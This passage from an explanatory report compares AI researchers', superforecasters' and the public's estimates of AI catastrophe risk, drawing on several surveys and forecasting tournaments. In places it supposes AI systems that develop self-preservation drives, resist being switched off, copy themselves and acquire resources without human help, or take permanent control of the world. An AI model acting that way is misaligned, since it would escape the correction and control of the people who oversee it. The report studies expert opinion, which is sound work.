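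Experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could take people who rarely use AI, give a random half of them a reason to use it every day for several months, and measure everyone's worry before and after. Because chance decides who gets the reason to use AI, a difference in worry afterwards would come from the use. To test whether worry makes people avoid AI, researchers could give a random half of another group alarming but accurate information and then record how much each half uses AI. If neither experiment had an effect, some other trait would be the most likely explanation for the link. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, is a cheaper alternative. It can show whether people start using AI before or after their worry falls, but something else, such as a new job, could still change both.

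Some researchers have run parts of such experiments. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) reports a trial in which participants received one of four AI tools for online discussion, or none, and answered questions about AI before and after. On one of those questions, no tool had a statistically significant effect. The tool that offered suggestions came closest, but chance alone would produce a difference that large 7% of the time. A single study session is a much smaller change than months of daily use. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments that varied a small piece of knowledge instead of use. Randomly chosen participants read a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their views, and all participants rated their trust in AI before and after. Trust in AI is not the same as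 worry about it, but researchers could add questions about particular harms, including extinction, to the same design.

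## Working in AI: how worried researchers are

People who build or study AI professionally know more about it than almost any user does. On most survey questions they are also far more optimistic about it than the public, which is the opposite of what we would expect if knowledge of AI produced worry. Yet when asked to estimate the chance of catastrophe, they typically say several percent.

### The same questions for experts and the public

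In 2024 the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 US adults and to 1,013 AI experts living in the US. The experts had written papers for or spoken at recent AI conferences, and had confirmed that their work or research related to AI. They included people who study AI's effects on society as well as people who build it. The percentages in the table come from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

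| Answer, 2024 | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 15 | 51 |
| More excited than concerned | 47 | 11 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56 | 17 |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76 | 24 |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39 | 64 |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37 | 57 |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70 | 66 |
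| Highly concerned about bias in AI's decisions | 55 | 55 |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57 | 55 |

The experts' general outlook is much more positive than the public's, even when people without a view are left out. By contrast, people without a view explained much of the gap in risk ratings between education levels. A third of the public were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them. Among those who chose benefit or harm, 36% of the public expected to benefit (24 ÷ (24 + 43)), compared with 84% of the experts (76 ÷ (76 + 15)).

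The gap almost disappeared for faults that AI systems already have, such as inaccurate answers and biased decisions. Experts and the public also agreed about control, and in both groups more people feared that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts were more pessimistic on a few questions. For example, 62% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

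Experts also disagree with one another, and there is a large gap between men and women. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Among the public, the gap was smaller, at 22% of men and 12% of women. Women who work in AI were therefore more hopeful than men in the general public.

The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the experts who answered were men, and McClain and colleagues did not weight the experts' answers. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%.

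### The chance of extinction

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about how likely they think a catastrophe is. The autumn 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the results.

A random subset of the sample, 1,321 people, estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Other wordings of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

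The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a lower median, 3%, but they were estimating only the chance of extinction by 2100. The question from Grace and colleagues set no deadline and also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them.

The median was also 5% in the group's 2022 survey, though only 149 people answered the question that year. Researchers in 2022 thought there was an even chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the later survey they gave 2047 as the date, but their estimate of the danger hardly changed. Few of them seem to think that the danger depends much on how soon such machines arrive.

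Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The answers are still good evidence of what researchers believe, and they show that people in the field do not regard catastrophe as science fiction.

### How hope and a risk of catastrophe fit together

Many researchers who are optimistic about AI also fear catastrophe. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

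So about a third of all the researchers were optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance (0.683 × 0.484 = 0.33). Optimists made up more than half of the 58% of respondents who gave such outcomes at least that chance (0.33 ÷ 0.58 = 0.57).

Another survey, which did not ask for probabilities, found a similar overlap between worry and optimism. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) describes work by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, rated both high, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive.

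A researcher can be optimistic about AI overall and still worry about catastrophe. Suppose she gives a 25% chance to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 15% to a neutral one, 12% to a bad one and 8% to an extremely bad one. She thinks a good outcome is much more likely than a bad one, 65% to 20%, but her 8% for an extremely bad outcome is higher than the median researcher's estimate.

There is also reason to expect the same person to hold both beliefs, because AI could cure most diseases or escape human control only if it became very powerful. Someone who expects machines to outperform people at everything therefore has more reason to expect either outcome than someone who expects AI to stay about as useful as a good search engine.

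O'Donovan and colleagues found some evidence of this in their own survey, which asked researchers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. The survey didn't define AGI, but people usually mean AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks. Of the researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named extinction or loss of control as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

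Whether AI is worth the risk depends on its expected benefit, the average value of all the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and not just on whether a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Suppose the imaginary researcher scores an extremely good outcome at +10, a good one at +3, a neutral one at 0 and a bad one at −3. Leaving out the worst case, her expected benefit is 0.25 × 10 + 0.40 × 3 − 0.12 × 3, or 3.34. Her 8% chance of the worst case, often called the tail risk, cancels that benefit if she scores the worst case at about −42. So if she thinks extinction is more than about four times as bad as the best outcome is good, she should expect AI to do harm on average, even though she thinks good outcomes are three times as likely as bad ones.

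Two researchers with identical forecasts could disagree about whether to slow AI down. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one.

### The worry that comes first

Surveys can also measure what researchers worry about most. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI. The first report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), described researchers as holding "diverse and divergent views" on innovation and responsibility.

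The researchers were as optimistic as Pew's experts about the balance of AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% thought the benefits outweighed or matched the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the UK public. Researchers and the public chose the same three harms most often from a list: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed far more about benefits. In the UK survey, 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, while fewer than 1% of the researchers said the same.

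The UCL team also asked researchers to write down their biggest worry about AI. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Only 3.4% wrote about existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible harm to humanity. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article for general readers, team member Ananya Karanam answered the title's question: "Our survey suggests not".

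Researchers can worry most about misinformation, which is happening now, and still give extinction a 5% chance. Grace and colleagues found something close to this. Of eleven AI scenarios, the spread of false information concerned the most researchers, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. In the same survey, more than half gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

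The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team used separate categories for answers about keeping AI under human control or in line with human values (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), and people losing their agency (1.0%). All four categories together come to about 10%, or a little less if some answers fell into more than one, so about nine in ten researchers thought first of something else.

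O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts surveys, by asking for a probability, treat researchers as if they had special access to the future and hide how uncertain they are. This is a fair criticism of the answers' precision, since a researcher who has never considered the matter can still type "5" into a box. But an open question has the opposite weakness, because it records only what comes to mind first. A researcher asked both questions could easily answer "fake news" to one and "5%" to the other, and be sincere in both.

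### More recent signs

AI has advanced a great deal since these researchers answered. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the group had run the survey again in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests more worry, but it comes from smaller or less representative groups.

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers worked at universities and at the companies that build the most advanced models. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, fearing that AI systems might begin to improve AI themselves. Researchers at companies took the idea of explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Twenty-five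 interviews can show what leading researchers have in mind, but not how common a view is.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" but that there was a real risk of its capabilities growing beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. The surveys show the same mixture of hope and fear. The signatories chose themselves, and the number who declined to sign is unknown. Individual researchers have gone further. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported that estimate from a leading researcher at Anthropic.

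*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) describes a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% preferred slower progress. Part of the rise may come from the wording, since the 2023 question was about AI progress as a whole and didn't include the option of stopping. If opinion has moved this far, the 2023 and 2024 figures understate how worried researchers are now.

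### Researchers who know the arguments

AI researchers differ in how alarmed they are about AI and in how much they know about the case for alarm. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether the two are related. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability a person assigns to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI from causing harm. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study.

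The answers fell into two clusters. One treats AI as a controllable tool. People who agreed that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other cluster treats advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent. It includes the beliefs that sufficiently advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

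However, 43% of all respondents thought the risks were overstated and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

Many of these experts barely knew the central concepts of AI safety. Field asked how well they knew each of several terms, and counted those who had never heard of a term or had only heard of it:

| Concept | Meaning | Hardly known to |
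|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |

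Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this as the share who had "heard of" it, which makes them look less familiar with the term than they were. Specialisation also explains some of the unfamiliarity, since more than 40% of the same experts hardly knew two established ideas from machine learning, empirical risk minimisation and Markov random fields. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half agreed that advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts.

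People less familiar with AI safety concepts also tended to be less concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap is large, but only about 26 people were familiar with the term, so the 15% is about four people.

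The few safety researchers in the sample could also account for most of the correlation. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, the differences between the two groups alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19, even if familiarity were unrelated to opinion among the other nine-tenths of the sample.

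Field suggests that sceptics' doubts may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If the arguments do persuade people who learn them, that would give some support to the argument from knowledge, as long as "knowledge" means familiarity with the case for danger and not skill at building AI. The most concerned people in the sample knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

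The opposite reading is that people who are already worried go and learn the arguments. Few people would study something called coherent extrapolated volition without a prior interest in the dangers of AI, just as few people learn the technical terms of homeopathy unless they are inclined to believe in it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example of how strong this kind of sorting can be. The audience at a Harvard event answered a version of the question from Grace and colleagues before the event began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. Differences in wording and date may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably reflects who chose to come.

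Both readings can be true of the same person, who might read an alarming article, become curious, learn the concepts and grow more worried. Field tried to test the effect of the arguments by randomly giving each participant one of four short passages. Three warned about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of existential risk. Concern rose slightly after participants read the passages, but not by enough to rule out chance, and all four had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the first reading, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes spent on a passage is little compared with years of professional experience.

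The larger AI Impacts survey is a better test of whether researchers dismiss the danger because they don't know the arguments. Some of its respondents had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, at most discussing them a few times. Their median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, so as a group they did not think the danger negligible. Grace and colleagues did find that researchers who had thought more about the risks seemed to give higher figures, which fits either reading.

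## Forecasting skill: why experts and superforecasters disagree

The AI researchers who put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% were answering a survey question and were not asked to defend the number. The figures of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast dangers to humanity, wrote out their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, while the others worked on subjects such as nuclear war and biological threats, or studied existential risk in general. The superforecasters had earned the title on questions about subjects such as foreign elections, protests and the price of gold.

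### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Everyone began by forecasting alone. The organisers then formed teams of superforecasters and teams of experts from every field, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again.

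For the main questions, every participant forecast how likely AI, nuclear war and other dangers were to cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received 45 randomly selected shorter-run questions, such as how much money developers would spend on the largest AI training run. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and together they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes.

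Accuracy was harder to reward for distant dates. In an ordinary contest the organisers wait for the event and pay whoever gave it the best probability, but nobody can do that for 2100. For dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger and colleagues had discussed before the tournament began. Each forecaster gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The forecasters who best predicted the others' answers scored highest. A forecaster who thinks AI has a 30% chance of causing extinction can say so and still win, as long as she predicts that the median expert will say about 3% and the median superforecaster about 0.4%. The hope is that forecasters will look hard at the evidence, because they have to predict the answers of other careful forecasters who are looking at it too.

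There is some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate on questions that resolve soon. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that it is unclear whether this holds for questions decades away.

People who scored well also tended to worry less. The top fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, which is lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole. This expert result gives only limited support to the low estimates because it comes from five people. The score may also favour some people for reasons that have little to do with foresight. Superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.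 The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Anyone who assumes others think as they do will also score well if their own estimate happens to be close to both medians.

### What each group predicted

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median forecasts that Hadshar reports for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI.

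| Outcome caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. The ratio shrinks for later dates, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about how soon AI could become that dangerous.

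The two groups were closer on how bad an AI catastrophe would be if one occurred. Dividing the 2100 median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 18% for superforecasters (0.38 ÷ 2.13) and 25% for AI experts (3 ÷ 12). These figures are rough, because the person with the middle answer to one question may not have the middle answer to the other. Still, both groups seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would have roughly a one in five chance of causing human extinction, and to have differed mainly over how likely a catastrophe was.

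The organisers also asked several hundred members of the public, recruited online. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the other two groups. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he at first wondered whether the tournament had taught them anything that random people on the internet could not. But the public's figure was fragile, and fell by several orders of magnitude when the organisers changed the format of the question. (An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.)

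All these forecasts date from before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In May 2023, the institute asked a few of the participants whether they wanted to change their answers, and most did not.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids

Experts and superforecasters disagree about the risk of extinction by 2100 from other dangers as well as from AI. If experts were alarmed by AI simply because they understood it, we might expect the two groups to agree about most other dangers. In this table, "experts" means specialists in the danger concerned, except in the last two rows, which draw on experts from every field.

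| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Natural events such as asteroid impacts | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

Measured as a ratio, nuclear specialists' estimates were about as far above the superforecasters' as AI specialists' estimates were. The Forecasting Research Institute described experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but it was comparing the gaps in percentage points, which were 2.6 for AI and about 0.5 for nuclear war.

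The better comparison depends on how the figures will be used. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would multiply the probability by the harm, so a figure eight times as high would justify about eight times the spending. A government that only wants to keep every such risk below 1% would care about the percentage points, since 3% is over its limit while 0.55% is within it.

The ratios make it less likely that the gap over AI comes from something only AI experts know. Whatever made the 29 AI specialists more pessimistic than superforecasters seems to have affected the nuclear specialists about as strongly, although there were only 14 of them. It didn't affect forecasts of natural disasters. Karger had thought that experts might just be worse at handling small probabilities, but took their agreement with superforecasters on events such as asteroid impacts as evidence against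 this. Forecasters can estimate a base rate for those events, meaning how often they have happened, from millions of years of evidence. Experts and superforecasters disagreed about risks that had no such record.

Participants who gave higher risk estimates for AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Their estimates for AI may therefore partly reflect their views on how fragile civilisation is.

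The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI. They gave engineered pathogens 0.8% and natural ones 1%, both lower than AI. (The organisers asked about pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament, because their funders feared that the discussion might spread dangerous information.) But they thought AI was the most likely of these to cause extinction, at 0.38%, followed by nuclear war at 0.074%, engineered pathogens at 0.01% and natural pathogens at 0.0018%. On their figures, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would lead to extinction, compared with about one AI catastrophe in six. They seem to have thought that people survive wars and plagues in remote places, and that an AI which had already killed hundreds of millions might be harder to hide from.

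### The spread inside each group

Medians make each group look more united than it was. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding those who answered zero. The AI experts' answers were higher and somewhat less scattered, ranging fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two very low outliers. The 15 people who studied existential risk in general were the most united, but their answers still varied by a factor of ten to a hundred.

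Estimates were more scattered for the near future. The AI experts' estimates for 2030 ranged over about ten orders of magnitude. Among superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, while the highest answer in the first stage was 21.9%.

Superforecasters' estimates vary far more among themselves than the two groups' medians differ. The medians for 2100 are about 0.9 orders of magnitude apart, while the superforecasters' own answers span eleven. Knowing that someone is a superforecaster makes a low estimate more likely but leaves much uncertainty about what that person thinks. This weakens the argument from forecasting, which treats superforecasters as one authority with one opinion. A reader who deferred to a randomly chosen superforecaster could end up with an estimate anywhere from zero to well above that of the median AI expert.

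A group's median forecast is often more accurate than most of its members' forecasts because errors in opposite directions cancel out. This works best when people have independent information. Superforecasters who share a distrust of dramatic predictions, or AI experts who have read the same alarming books, may be wrong in the same direction, and taking the median doesn't correct that. Some of the very small probabilities may also not be literal estimates. People rarely need to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, and a forecaster may type either to mean "no".

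### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the groups together. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% in the first stage to 0.38% at the end, and the AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The gap narrowed because the experts lowered their estimates. The superforecasters lowered theirs too, which moved them slightly away from the experts.

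Karger found that chance could not easily explain the change in the experts' median if each forecast is treated as independent, but he was reluctant to credit persuasion. Teammates influence one another, so their forecasts aren't independent. News about AI safety during the tournament may also have reassured some experts. Many experts also dropped out (about half, by one reader's count, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters), so the later median may partly reflect who stayed.

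Some of the arguments were unproductive. Karger recalled experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, a 2020 book in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at 10%. Superforecasters replied that this was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. On other questions, people changed their forecasts after teammates pointed out facts they had missed.

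Participants gave mixed accounts in comments on the institute's posts. One remembered his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another said that someone on his team thought human extinction was impossible unless God chose to end the world. A third had seen people give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which can't be right, since anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. A few mistakes like these barely shift a median of 88 answers, but they do more to weaken the claim that the tournament gave each side's best arguments a fair hearing.

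Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. He wanted to focus on a few points, such as when AI would become dangerous if its goals were wrong. He said that many of the other superforecasters saw the latest advances in AI as more of the hype that had disappointed people before, and that he could not persuade them to look closely enough at the evidence to see why he disagreed.

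Karger and colleagues offer a less charitable explanation, which applies to both sides. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is tempting when nobody will check the answer for decades. If they had weighed each new argument impartially, their views should have moved closer together over the four months. In support, the researchers found that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

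### What they disagreed about

The experts and superforecasters were not far apart on what AI would be able to do. The median AI expert expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2060. The median expert expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the median superforecaster by 2050.

They disagreed much more about what would follow. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year. A superforecaster could therefore expect AI to write bestsellers and still expect regulators, habits and bottlenecks to slow its spread into ordinary life.

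After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or that transforms the world just as profoundly. Hadshar gives the results for the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who replied.

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
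| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

When both groups supposed that AGI had arrived, which removes any disagreement about when it will, the ratio between their forecasts narrowed only from about nine to about six. Timing therefore explains a small part of the disagreement, and beliefs about what AGI would do explain more. Extending the deadline to 2200 narrowed the ratio further, to a little over two.

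The table can also be used to update the 2022 forecasts. The median superforecaster gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. Someone who has since become nearly certain of it, but otherwise trusts the superforecasters' judgement, should replace 0.225% with about 1%. That is still only half the experts' forecast before they were asked to assume AGI.

The teams' written explanations show why the superforecasters' estimates stayed so low even then. Many thought that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, and argued that an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt them down, since they pose no threat to it. Others expected governments to regulate AI once it became dangerous, or thought that nobody would give it control of nuclear weapons.

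Those who gave higher figures answered that an AI would not need to hunt people down. It might make the planet uninhabitable while pursuing some other aim, for example by cooling it so that computers run better. They thought companies and armies would give AI control of vital systems because it was efficient. They also pointed out that safety measures have to work every time, and that a single careless developer could cause a disaster.

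The Sahara argument is strong against extinction as the organisers defined it, but much weaker against other outcomes people fear. If AI took permanent control of the world and left two million people alive in the desert, the tournament would count that as survival. A commenter on Hadshar's post wondered what the forecasters would have said about a permanent loss of control. The tournament's wording may have made the superforecasters seem less worried about AI than they were. However, their forecast for catastrophe was also far below the experts', which the Sahara argument does little to explain.

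### Twenty-two people chosen to disagree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and one subject. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would settle the matter. The 22 participants were generalist forecasters and domain experts, 11 of them sceptical about the risk from AI and 11 concerned. They forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, such as a human population below one million for at least a million years.

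After participants had spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, the sceptics' median forecast had moved from 0.1% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The groups remained far apart, which fits the subtitle of the journal article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025).

The organisers considered four explanations for the gap: the two sides hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments, they expected different things in the next few years, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different views of how the world works that went well beyond AI. Karger thought the evidence went against the first two and supported the others. He said that by the end, participants largely understood one another's arguments and still disagreed.

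Much of the work went into finding cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The organisers wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, so that people could see by then who was closer to the truth. One of the best was whether an independent group such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all without human help. Another, for the concerned group, was whether two major powers would go to war for at least a year. This question may have mattered to them because a war would push governments to race ahead with AI.

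If METR reached that conclusion, the sceptics' credence in catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave this only about a 1% chance. To be consistent, their credence must fall slightly in the other 99% of cases, to about 0.09%, so that the average matches their current belief (0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%). So the sceptics expected their opinion to be almost unchanged by 2030, and even the result that would alarm them most would leave them far below the concerned group. The best single crux was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap between the groups.

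The two sides disagree because they have different starting points. A sceptic might start from the fact that humanity has survived so far and that past predictions of doom have a poor record, and so require strong evidence before taking a new one seriously. Someone in the concerned group might start from the thought that people are about to build something more capable than themselves, and so require strong evidence that this is safe. Each side puts the burden of proof on the other, and neither starting point can be tested by 2030.

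A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false. To update, a person multiplies their odds on the claim by that ratio. For the sceptics, going from 0.1% to 1% means a likelihood ratio of about ten, since odds of 1 to 999 become 10 to 999. If the concerned group judged the same evidence to be equally strong, their odds of 1 to 3 would become 10 to 3, and their credence would go from 25% to 77%. The two groups would agree about the strength of the evidence but end up much further apart in percentage points. Moving a sceptic from 0.1% to 25% would take a likelihood ratio of about 333.

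The groups did agree on some important things. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 there would be AI that outperforms people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also fairly close. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a wider set of terrible outcomes, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing.

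Karger concluded that the disagreement is largely about timing. That is plausible, but the two questions differ in outcome as well as deadline, so it is hard to know how much each difference contributes to the sceptics' increase from 0.12% to 30%. If they thought the danger was the same every year, a 30% chance over a thousand years would imply about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12% they gave for existential catastrophe. They must therefore believe that this century is much safer than later ones, that most of the terrible outcomes would fall short of extinction or permanent collapse, or both.

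The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so it was bound to find a large gap. The concerned group's final median was 20%, about 167 times the sceptics' 0.12%. In the tournament, whose organisers did not recruit people for opposing views, the AI experts' median was 8 times the superforecasters'. The two studies did not ask about quite the same events, but most of the difference between these ratios probably comes from the choice of participants. The 20% and 0.12% medians therefore don't represent what experts and superforecasters in general think.

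The choice of participants weakens the other findings less. Picking people for their opposite views on risk makes it more striking that they gave almost the same forecast for powerful AI, and it doesn't explain why the sceptics expected so little from their own best crux. It could explain some of the failure to converge, since people with extreme views may be harder to persuade. But the tournament's participants hardly changed their views either, and many of them held moderate ones.

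## Whose forecasts about AI proved right

The superforecasters and the AI experts still disagreed widely after four months of argument. Participants in the 2022 tournament also forecast many events only a few years away, and some of those questions now have answers. If one group did clearly better on them, that would be a reason to trust its forecasts of catastrophe too.

### The tournament's first results

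By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, overall, superforecasters tied with experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked near the third percentile of the tournament.

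The two groups differed more on AI. This table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of dozens of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
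| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
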